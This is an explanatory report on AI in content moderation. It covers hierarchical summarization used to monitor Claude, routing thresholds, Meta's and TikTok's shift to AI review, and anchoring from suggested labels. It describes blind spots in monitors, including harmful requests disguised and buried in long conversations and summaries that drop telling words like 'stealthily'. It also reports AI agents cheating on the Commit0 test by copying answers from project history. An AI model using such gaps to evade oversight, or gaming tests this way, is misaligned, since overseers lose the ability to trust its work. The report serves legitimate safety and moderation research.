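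### How summaries of summaries work

Summarising removes much more than paraphrasing does, since one short description can replace hundreds of conversations. Anthropic uses summaries to look for misuse of its Claude models. The main reason is scale, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) also mentions the distressing content that human reviewers might otherwise have to read.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic checks what people do with a version of Claude that can operate a computer. This is difficult because a single action often looks innocent. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. A reviewer has to see many requests together to tell the difference.

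The method has four steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of words and images, into a few hundred words or less. It records what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites the interactions that best support it.
3. The model assigns the pattern to a level of harm, and the system uses this to pick out users for human review.
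4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

The model also has instructions to flag harmful behaviour that its list of harms does not explicitly cover, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, for example. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using the same method against harmful cyber activity, alongside models that check conversations for specific violations in real time.

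Clio, an earlier Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users. It summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and gives each group a title, so that an analyst can browse topics without reading the conversations. In one case, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Clio grouped their requests. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found a coordinated spam operation. Clio is much less useful for rare events, because a single extreme request doesn't form a group.

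### How accurate the summaries are

Anthropic staff compared individual summaries of computer use with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the behaviour was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor faults. In a separate check of 200 conversations for Clio, raters found that summaries were accurate for 93% of ordinary conversations and 98% of those that safety software had flagged.

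The company rated its own system, and it has since replaced the models it rated. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a low error rate can matter when a report combines hundreds of summaries. If 2% are seriously incomplete, a user with 300 interactions will have about six incomplete summaries. Those six would hardly affect the search for a click farm, whose pattern recurs in every interaction, but they could matter a great deal if only one of the 300 interactions was dangerous.

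The errors may not be random either. In the Clio check, the main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several topics left out some requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, but it can only do this when it detects the harm. Someone could try to hide a request by disguising it and burying it in a long conversation. Sumers and colleagues keep their exact instructions to the model secret to make such attacks harder.

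Clio also did worse on harmful subjects in one test. Tamkin and colleagues generated artificial conversations on known topics and checked whether Clio sorted them correctly. It got 94% of the ordinary ones right, but only 84% of those on topics such as making illegal drugs. The researchers partly blame the model's evasiveness about such subjects, but the same evasiveness had made the artificial conversations worse, and some of the harmful topics overlapped. The test therefore can't show how much of the gap came from poor summaries.

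The reports on whole patterns of use are harder to check than the individual summaries. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable, after comparing the model's harm ratings with the reviewers' conclusions. But the reviewers read the model's report first, which could have anchored their judgement, and they opened the original interactions only when the report suggested a violation. This procedure is good at catching false accusations, but it can easily miss a harmful user whose report looks innocent.

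### Whether summaries help to catch misuse

An accurate summary may still do little to improve detection. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They used a task set called CUAHarm to give AI systems that operate a computer 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing login details. A second model, the monitor, read what these systems did and decided whether each task was malicious.

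In the first version of the paper, summarising the steps before judging them raised detection by at most 3.9 percentage points, or about two of the 52 tasks. In the revised version, the gains were up to 13 points and were larger for stronger monitors. Even the smaller gain might be worthwhile, since monitors without summaries caught only about 77% of the harmful tasks on average in the revised results.

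But Tian and colleagues counted only how many harmful tasks the monitors caught, not how many harmless ones they would have flagged by mistake. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, so the summaries may just have made the monitors more likely to flag any task. The monitors were also AI models, and human reviewers might gain more or less from the same summaries.

One of their examples shows how easily a short description can leave out what matters. They told a system to copy image files "stealthily" so that someone could steal them later. A monitor given the system's reasoning, which included this word, flagged the task, but a monitor given only the commands treated it as ordinary file management. A summary reading "copied the user's images to a new folder" would be accurate but would probably mislead a person in the same way.

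### Omission, softening and invention

A summary can mislead by leaving something out, making it sound milder or adding something that isn't in the original. *FineSurE* (2024), a method for evaluating summaries, gives separate scores for completeness, which falls when key facts are missing, and faithfulness, which falls when the summary distorts the original or adds to it. A summary that keeps every fact but softens the tone can still score well on both.

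Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write a birthday message to his former partner. He then asks how to find her new address and adds that he will make her sorry she left. The table shows how each error might affect a summary of this conversation.

| Error | Misleading summary | Can a reviewer notice it without the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The user wanted help with a birthday message." | Almost never, unless the summary is oddly short for a long conversation |
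| Softening | "The user, upset after a breakup, wanted to get back in touch with his former partner." | Rarely, because the summary is plausible and consistent |
| Invention | "The user asked where to buy a gun near her home." | Sometimes, if it contradicts another detail or something the reviewer already knows |

Of these errors, reviewers have the best chance of catching an invention that makes someone look guilty. If the summary falsely mentioned a gun, the reviewer would open the conversation and find no gun. An invented excuse is much more dangerous. If the summary falsely said that the woman had asked the man to visit, the reviewer might close the case. Omission and softening also usually make a conversation look more innocent, so they tend to remove the reviewer's reason to check it.

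Safety filters can keep harmful text out of a summary. In *LFOSum* (2024), which tested summaries of online reviews, one Google model's safety mechanism blocked several summaries that contained offensive remarks. When the researchers limited the length of the summaries, fewer were blocked because the model was "prioritizing safer content". The other models tested didn't have this problem. A filter like this would be a serious problem in a tool for reviewing abuse, because it would remove the sentences the reviewer needs.

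There is also some evidence of softening, though mostly from milder material. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most models changed the framing of about 15% of the texts they summarised, and one small model changed 34.5%. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These were older models, and toning down praise is different from toning down a threat. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar drift in essay writing, where people who relied heavily on a model were 68.9% more likely to end up with a neutral position than people who wrote without one.

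Standard automatic scores are unlikely to reveal such changes. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a study of news summaries, calls shifts of perspective "largely invisible to standard summarization metrics". It also found that models sometimes add a slant that the human-written summary lacks, so they don't always err towards neutrality. A platform would have to have people who have read the originals measure which way the summaries of its own material err.

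### Using the summary to find the original

Summaries are safer when reviewers use them to decide what to open, then judge the original. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that works this way for reviewing AI systems' actions on programming tasks. It summarises each action in general terms, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights the areas where one system behaves differently from the others. The reviewer clicks on a point to read what the system actually did.

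This helped uncover cheating on Commit0, a test in which AI systems rewrite missing code. Some had copied the answers from the project's saved history. After the test's maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

A model working alone might have missed cheating like this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another test, it called looking through the history "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick. Claude's first description was reasonable, since programmers often look through a project's history, but a reviewer who saw only that description would have had little reason to look further.

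Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating. On three sets of data, the tool's order put it at position 1, 4 and 3 on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. When the tool mapped the raw actions instead of summaries, the positions were 3, 8 and 31. Summaries helped on all three sets, and by a lot on the third. The researchers used fixed rules to identify cheating, so the comparison doesn't show how often human reviewers would recognise a case when they reached it.

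The approach finds behaviour that is more common in one group than in others, so abuse spread evenly across all users wouldn't stand out. Cheating on a programming test also isn't the kind of material that distresses moderators, and neither Zhong and colleagues nor the Anthropic teams measured whether summaries reduced reviewers' distress. Reading fewer originals should reduce exposure, but those that remain would be the worst ones, and a reviewer might see them one after another.

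Links to the originals help only when a summary makes a reviewer suspicious, so reviewers still need to check some unflagged originals.

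## What changes when a model decides which items people see?

Routing can spare reviewers far more harmful material than blurring or softening can, because they never open the items a model decides alone. But the reviewers who remain may see more harmful material in a day than they did before, and nobody sees the harmful items that the model wrongly clears. The new mix of material can also shift reviewers' sense of what counts as harmful.

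### Two thresholds

In a common arrangement, a model gives each reported post a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rules. The platform picks two thresholds, for example 0.95 and 0.02. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, clears those below the lower one, and sends only the rest to human reviewers.

Suppose users report 100,000 posts, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the model divides them like this:

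| Pile | Posts | Harmful posts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 7,000 | 6,800 | 97% |
| Sent to people | 10,000 | 2,800 | 28% |
| Cleared automatically | 83,000 | 400 | 0.5% |

Routing cuts the number of harmful posts reviewers see by 72%, from all 10,000 to 2,800. But it shrinks the queue by 90%, so the share of harmful posts in it rises from 10% to 28%. A reviewer who handles 500 posts a day used to see about 50 harmful ones and now sees 140.

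Whether this protects the remaining reviewers depends on what the employer does with the time saved. At 500 posts a day, the original 100,000 posts took 200 working days, and the new queue takes 20. If the employer cuts the quota to about 180 posts a day, each reviewer again sees 50 harmful posts a day. The queue then takes 56 working days, which is still 72% fewer than before.

We can't tell from the surveys of moderators how much worse 140 harmful posts a day would be than 50. The harmless posts may also have given reviewers some relief, though experiments that put pleasant clips or pictures between disturbing ones have had conflicting results on whether that helps.

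Reviewers never see the 400 harmful posts in the cleared pile, so recall cannot exceed 96%. If they catch 85% of the harmful posts in their queue, they remove 2,380, which brings recall to 91.8% when added to the model's 6,800. Without a model, reviewers with the same catch rate would reach a recall of 85%. Their catch rate on the new queue could drop to 61% before the routed system's recall fell below 85%.

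This arithmetic makes routing look somewhat better than it is, because it counts every harmful post equally. The posts that a model removes with confidence are probably the blatant ones, and the 400 it clears could include coded threats that matter more than many of the 6,800.

The platform is also less likely to hear about harmful posts the model wrongly cleared than about harmless posts it wrongly removed. The people who wrote the 200 harmless posts it removed have a reason to appeal. Someone whose threat stays up won't complain, and the person who reported it may give up after learning that the platform found nothing wrong.

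Setting the lower threshold more cautiously would help with several of these problems. Suppose the platform lowers it so that 20,000 posts, 200 of them harmful, move from the cleared pile to the queue. The highest possible recall rises to 98%. Harmful posts again make up 10% of the queue, so each reviewer sees 50 a day instead of 140. Reviewers see 200 more harmful posts in total, but the main cost is to the employer, who must pay for three times as much reviewing.

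### How the mix of a queue changes judgement

Automatic clearing raises the share of harmful items in the reviewers' queue, while automatic removal lowers it. If the platform in the example used only one of them, the mix of material its reviewers saw would depend heavily on which one it chose.

| What the model does | Posts people see | Harmful posts among them | Harmful posts in a day's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
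| Nothing | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Only clears | 17,000 | 9,600 | 282 |
| Only removes | 93,000 | 3,200 | 17 |
| Clears and removes | 10,000 | 2,800 | 140 |

Meta has described doing both. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), language models took items out of review queues when they were highly confident that the items broke no rules, which left reviewers with content that was more likely to violate. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that AI would take on "repetitive reviews of graphic content", which should remove a lot of obvious harm from the queue. Meta says its software also ranks content for review by how severe it is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so reviewers probably get much of the worst material first.

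Psychologists have studied how such changes affect people's judgement, though mostly outside moderation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and need more convincing that they have found something. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later found that when nearly every display contained a target, people missed very few but raised more false alarms.

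Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, for their 2013 paper *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer.

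Other experiments suggest that people become stricter when harm is rare. In the 2018 study *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When threatening faces became rarer, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

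Applied to moderation, the findings predict the following:

| | Filter takes out benign posts, so harm is common in the queue | Filter takes out obvious harm, so harm is rare in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Rare targets in visual search | Fewer missed violations, more false alarms | More missed violations, fewer false alarms |
| Concepts that widen or narrow | Borderline posts start to look acceptable | Borderline posts start to look harmful |

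These predictions mostly concern different kinds of post, so they conflict less than they seem to. After a filter has removed the obvious harm, a reviewer might overlook a gun in the corner of a video frame, even though it would be easy to judge once noticed. The same reviewer might also delete a bitter political insult, which is easy to notice but hard to judge.

The effect of rarity on people's judgments also appears to depend on feedback. Wanyi Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2021, in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, that people became more reluctant to report a rare target if they learned after each answer whether they were right, but widened their definition of it if they got no feedback. Moderators who hear about their mistakes only in occasional audits are closer to the people without feedback, so a queue with little harm in it may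 make them too strict about borderline posts.

The net effect is hard to predict when a model both clears and removes items. In the example, harm becomes more common in the queue, which should narrow reviewers' idea of what counts as harmful. But the remaining harm is also less blatant, and the experiments with dots and tools did not test these two changes together.

Reviewers' accuracy will probably fall even if their judgement is as good as before, because the model handles the easy posts and leaves them the hard ones. An employer who compares their accuracy before and after the change could mistake the fall for worse judgement. The model could also look better than people if the comparison uses people's error rate on the hard posts and the model's error rate on all posts.

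Meta trains its technology on reviewers' decisions, so a shift in their standards can spread to the model, as it can with ratings of softened text. Because reviewers mainly label items in the middle pile, training on their labels does little to correct mistakes in the cleared pile.

Even official statistics depend on reviewers' standards. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples.

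### Does low confidence pick out the model's mistakes?

Routing improves accuracy only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong and people do better on those items. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering academic knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception. None of the tasks involved moderating violent or sexual posts, but a moderation system that routes by confidence relies on the same two conditions.

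GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer and its average stated confidence in that answer. Three to five people also answered each question, from a pool of more than 420 online participants. The researchers left 300 fact questions out of the routing test because the model got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to set confidence thresholds and the other 952 to test them.

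On those 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of participants 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or four more correct answers than the model alone. Three were on questions that required a web search and one was in graduate-level science. Routing did not improve accuracy on the deception tasks, which most resemble supervising an AI system.

Even the gain of four answers may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues calculate that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect. They also report the result for the best of three routing rules, which makes the gain look slightly larger than a platform should expect.

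Part of the problem was that people could seldom correct the model. The model got 31% of the questions wrong, and the majority of people were right on fewer than a third of those (8.9% of all questions). Perfect routing would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy.

The actual rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Xu and colleagues had already rescaled the scores to match the model's real accuracy more closely. Rescaling corrects general overconfidence, but it can't move a confident wrong answer below a hesitant right one. On a platform, a harmful post that the model confidently misjudged would be cleared.

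Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the 122 test-set questions where the model was least confident. One showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With this help, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Majority votes improved much less, from 43 questions right to 47, compared with 46 for the model alone.

Most of the individual gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. The two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance. But when the model was wrong, people did no worse with the suggestions than without them, so the suggestions seem to have left errors uncorrected rather than caused new ones. Participants also tended to anchor on the first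 answer and dismiss the second, even when it was correct.

In the subtask condition, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. It sent people the answers it was less than 80% confident about, which were about a fifth of the total, and then combined everything into a final answer. This helped with questions that divide naturally into parts. On questions about long articles, accuracy by majority vote rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, though there were only 16 such questions.

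With the subtask method, accuracy fell to zero on the 17 deception questions. The model had divided up the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, so people never got to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Over all 122 questions, the subtask method got 29.5% right by majority vote, compared with 35.2% for people who had no help.

When the researchers combined these methods with routing across all 952 questions, the two-answer condition reached 69.3% and the subtask condition 69.2%. Neither did better than routing questions to people who had no help.

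Trained moderators might add more than these participants did, since they know the platform's rules and often the local slang. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which covered only fact-checking, in which routing gained 1.6 points. In one set of deception questions, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. A platform might therefore do better to send some kinds of posts to people, such as satire or posts in a dialect the model handles badly, even when the model is confident about them.

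### Meta's move to AI review

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It then raised the upper threshold, requiring more confidence before removing content, and switched off some error-prone systems. By its own count, this halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

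Meta's plans of March 2026 go much further. The company said it would rely less on outside vendors, which include companies like Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each model with the company's most experienced reviewers before using it. People will still make the final decision on appeals from users who lose their accounts.

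In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper also said Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Insiders said the main aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for AI investment. Meta denied this and pointed to better quality.

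Halving the number of requests doesn't necessarily halve exposure to harmful material. The remaining reviewers may be much better off if the models took mostly graphic videos, but their queue is now more distressing if the models took mostly harmless posts. Neither Meta's announcements nor the summaries of the Financial Times report give figures for what these reviewers see.

Meta's main evidence for better quality is that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The 13% is relative, so if reviewers made 100 mistakes in a given number of decisions, the models would make 87. If the test was fair, this improvement would prevent many errors on platforms of this size, and sparing people this work needn't reduce accuracy on average.

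But Meta's statements don't include the underlying error rates or describe the posts in the test, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison was fair. An average can also hide much worse results in particular languages or on rare kinds of harm. The test compared models and people working separately, so it doesn't show how many of the models' mistakes a human reviewer would have caught.

Meta employees described such mistakes in interviews that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts the interviews in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and took down posts that broke no rules. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one employee said even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to get a mistake fixed. Meta denied that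 its moderation was dysfunctional, repeated its 13% figure and said users could appeal.

The employees' accounts and Meta's figure could both be accurate. Staff hear about the cases that go wrong without seeing the millions that go right, and some may fear for their jobs. But they are well placed to notice failures in a particular language or a breakdown in appeals, which would barely show up in a global average. The insiders in the Financial Times report also said Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denied.

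Appeals are the main way to correct a wrong removal that no person reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who lost their Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Meta says people make the final decision in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with this report unless many users never reach that stage.

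The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, welcome the prospect of sparing reviewers some of the most "odious and harmful content" (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also want Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones, and to regularly audit the models' actual performance. Publishing the results by language would do much to settle the dispute between Meta and its staff.

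### TikTok's cuts, and what the companies count

TikTok is making a similar change. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). In July 2026, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore, it revealed plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety (RMIT, 2026, *The Repost*). TikTok described the Dublin cuts as part of a move to new technology, but it may also outsource some of the work, which would expose other workers to some of the harmful material, possibly with less support.

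TikTok says it removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated technology. This shows how much harmful material people no longer have to find. But the 97% is a share of removed videos, so it doesn't measure how many harmful videos stayed up.

A figure like this can rise when oversight gets worse. In the 100,000-post example, the model accounts for 74% of the harmful posts the platform removes. If overworked reviewers caught half as many, the model's share would rise to 85%, although more harmful posts would stay online.

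Meta's error rates also depend on what it divides by. The company reports wrongly removing less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Since people posted hundreds of billions of items, that could mean more than 100 million wrongful removals. Social Media Today cites another Meta figure, an "enforcement precision" of 90%, which implies that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both figures can be true because the platforms remove only a small fraction of what people post. Social Media Today also points out that a company can reduce its mistakes by removing less.

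Prevalence, an estimate of how much harmful content remains on a platform, is the closest measure of what the platform has missed. Meta has begun to use AI to measure prevalence also. If the measuring model misses the same kinds of content as the model that clears posts, a coded threat could pass both, and the published prevalence would stay low. People would have to check a random sample of cleared posts to detect such misses.

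## Do suggested labels change the judgements they are meant to speed up?

Suggested labels can move people's judgements much closer to the model's, sometimes without saving any time. The clearest evidence comes from questions that leave room for interpretation. Moderators who apply a written policy seem to be influenced less, and some work faster or more accurately when a model highlights the evidence in a post. But if a company tests a model against labels that people made with that model's suggestions, the model will look better than it is.

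### An experiment with 20 labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about Covid-19. The crowdworkers chose from 20 labels, many of them for reasons behind a speaker's health decisions, and could apply several to a quote or none. Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers registered their plan in advance and compared five groups:

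| Source of suggestions | How they appeared | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| None | No suggestions | 54 |
| GPT-4 | A line of text headed "Suggested tags" | 78 |
| GPT-4 | The same line, saying the tags came from AI | 79 |
| GPT-4 | Already highlighted among the answer options | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 | A line of text headed "Suggested tags" | 91 |

Every group that got suggestions took longer, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. These groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. Two more groups labelled 200 quotes from discussions in Boston, and the one with suggestions was again slower (84 seconds against 72).

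The full text of Schroeder and colleagues' paper reports 410 participants, but the abstract in the conference's online record reports 350. The design may have called for 350, since it had seven groups of 50 people with 20 quotes each. Some people labelled fewer than 20 quotes because the researchers reassigned tasks, which would explain the higher count.

People with suggestions generally felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, by a small to medium amount, but their actual understanding didn't measurably change. About 12% of answers to hidden test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups. But nearly everyone had agreed on the test questions in a trial run, so the questions could detect little besides inattention.

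The labels themselves changed much more. Without help, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When people were shown GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them, and telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 28–38%.

This could mislead anyone who counts the labels. In four of the 200 quotes, a majority of unassisted labellers found that the speaker had based their vaccine decision on data. With text suggestions from GPT-4, a majority found this in 19 quotes. A health department reading the assisted results would think that data mattered to almost five times as many people as the unassisted results indicate.

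The suggestions also made both models look far more accurate, even though neither model had changed any of its answers. Schroeder and colleagues scored the models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels people had made with its help. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

### How the inflation works

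Suppose a model agrees with independent human labels on a share *p* of items. When reviewers see its suggestions, they still agree with it on those items, and they adopt its label on a share *a* of the rest. The measured agreement is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*

If the model agrees with people on 70% of items and they adopt its label on half of the rest, measured agreement rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85. This 15-percentage-point increase doesn't reflect any improvement in the model.

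A better model doesn't reduce the share of disagreements that suggested labels hide. If the model matches independent reviewers on a share *p* of items, and reviewers adopt a share *a* of the labels they would otherwise have rejected, the measured disagreement is (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). If reviewers adopt half of those labels, a model that differs from independent reviewers on 4% of items will appear to differ on 2%.

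The formula also gives a rough estimate of how strongly the suggestions influenced people in the New York experiment. For agreement to rise from 40% to 81–87%, majorities must have adopted about 68–78% of the suggested labels they would otherwise have left out. Individuals may have been swayed less often than that, because a label needs only three votes out of five, so changing one person's mind can be enough to change the result.

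### When the labels go back into a model

Platforms use reviewers' decisions to train their filters and to test them, as Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, a study of moderation at Google. Suggested labels can therefore create a loop:

1. A model suggests labels, some of them wrong.
2. Reviewers accept some of the wrong ones.
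3. The developer trains the next model on the accepted labels, so it learns the old model's mistakes.
4. The developer tests the next model on labels made in the same way, which count those mistakes as correct answers.

The test can then hide real progress. Imagine 100 posts that either break a rule or don't. The old model judges 70 correctly, and reviewers adopt its answer on 15 of the 30 it gets wrong. A new model judges 80 correctly, namely the same 70 and ten of the other 30. If those ten corrections are spread evenly, the assisted labels give the following scores:

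| Posts | Old model's matches | New model's matches |
|---|---|---|
| 70 that both models judge correctly | 70 | 70 |
| 15 where reviewers adopted the old model's mistake | 15 | 10 |
| 15 where reviewers rejected the old model's mistake | 0 | 5 |
| Score out of 100 | 85 | 85 |

The new model is ten points better, but the two models score the same. The new model loses credit for five posts where it is right and the test is wrong, and gains credit for ten where it repeats the old model's mistake. If reviewers adopted more than half of the old model's mistakes, the new model would score worse than the old one.

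Developers can avoid this by testing on labels that people made without suggestions. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) did something close to this in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, another study at Google. They deliberately built a loop in which models gave moderators hints and then learned from the moderators' labels. Within three months the models improved by 5–9% on three policy areas, measured against labels that moderators had made without pre-filled suggestions.

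Pangakis and Wolken (2025) similarly found in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that GPT-4's labels were generally good but differed considerably from human judgement on many tasks. Developers therefore need human labels to identify those tasks, and labels that people merely approved are a poor substitute. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores also sway models that grade answers, so a second model may not be an independent check if it can see the first verdict.

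### Experts are not immune

Crowdworkers may give in to suggestions because they know little about the subject. Two small studies suggest that expertise is not enough protection.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Suggestions more than doubled their speed, from 96 words a minute to 225, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The experts' agreement with the model, corrected for chance, also rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and the model's apparent precision rose from 44% to 71%.

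Suggestions also affected which topics the experts thought of. In an earlier stage, the two experts who worked without the model's list drew up a joint list of 27 topics, while the two who had seen it settled on 12. The model had missed policing and surveillance, a topic that experts later insisted on keeping. With only two people in each group, some of this difference could be due to the individuals.

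Warning analysts about anchoring did not restore independent judgement in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), where six analysts labelled school improvement plans. Agreement with the model was 55% without suggestions, 73% with them, and 71% when the suggestions came with an explicit warning. Six analysts are too few to show whether the warning had a small effect.

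The analysts were no faster with ordinary suggestions, but 22% faster when the suggestions came with a warning. Akter and colleagues suspect the analysts sped up because they read less critically. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, since every analyst did the documents with the warning last.

Even when an answer can be checked, people may not check it carefully. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked a model's entries for tables of emissions data. When they had to supply a correction for every entry they marked as wrong, they corrected fewer errors, apparently because some avoided the extra work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. A moderation tool that lets reviewers accept a label with one click but requires a reason for rejecting it could have the same effect.

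### Highlights and explanations for moderators

The results are more encouraging for professional moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no help, and a third came with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. The rest had coloured highlights marking the target of the attack and the words used, with tags such as "dehumanising comparison".

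The policy rules had no effect on speed, and most moderators looked at them only when in doubt. The highlights cut the average time by 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. For someone who reviews 500 posts a day, that saves about 11 minutes. Three moderators were slower with highlights, but all three had started with them and may still have been getting used to the posts.

Accuracy didn't change significantly, even when the explanations were wrong. A tenth of the posts were harmless but came with an explanation of why they broke the rules, and another tenth were hateful but came with the wrong explanation. Moderators made about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts under each condition, so a large rise in harmless posts judged to break the rules would probably have shown up.

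However, the experiment didn't test the opposite mistake, suggesting that a hateful post is harmless, because every explanation implied that the post broke a rule. That mistake is the most likely to leave a threat online. Also, people mostly wrote the explanations, because the best model available at the time was too unreliable, and the researchers added the errors themselves. A real model's errors might be more or less convincing.

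At Google, Thomas and colleagues highlighted keywords that a language model had picked out as reasons for its verdict. Over two weeks, reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in review time. These are large gains, but the reviewers had volunteered for the feature and were compared with their own work in the previous two weeks, either of which could have inflated the result. The researchers report only overall precision and recall, which could hide a decline on the posts the model got wrong. They also mention the risk that reviewers will be biased towards agreeing with the model.

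Deodhar and colleagues gave video moderators hints about where a violation might be. The first version plotted a model's scores along the video's timeline, and the second marked segments for moderators to accept or reject. Moderators' accuracy, measured against the verdicts of more experienced reviewers, improved with the graphs and improved further with the segments. Among videos with violations, the graphs cut review time by 14% for videos longer than ten minutes and by 20% for videos longer than half an hour.

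The researchers saw little sign of automation bias because moderators accepted only 35% of the suggested segments, close to the 40% precision for which the system was tuned. But these rates could be close even if moderators accepted the wrong segments. The 56% of marked violations that didn't overlap with any suggestion are better evidence that moderators were still looking for themselves. The experienced colleagues may also have seen suggestions, which would have brought the two groups' verdicts closer whether or not the suggestions were right.

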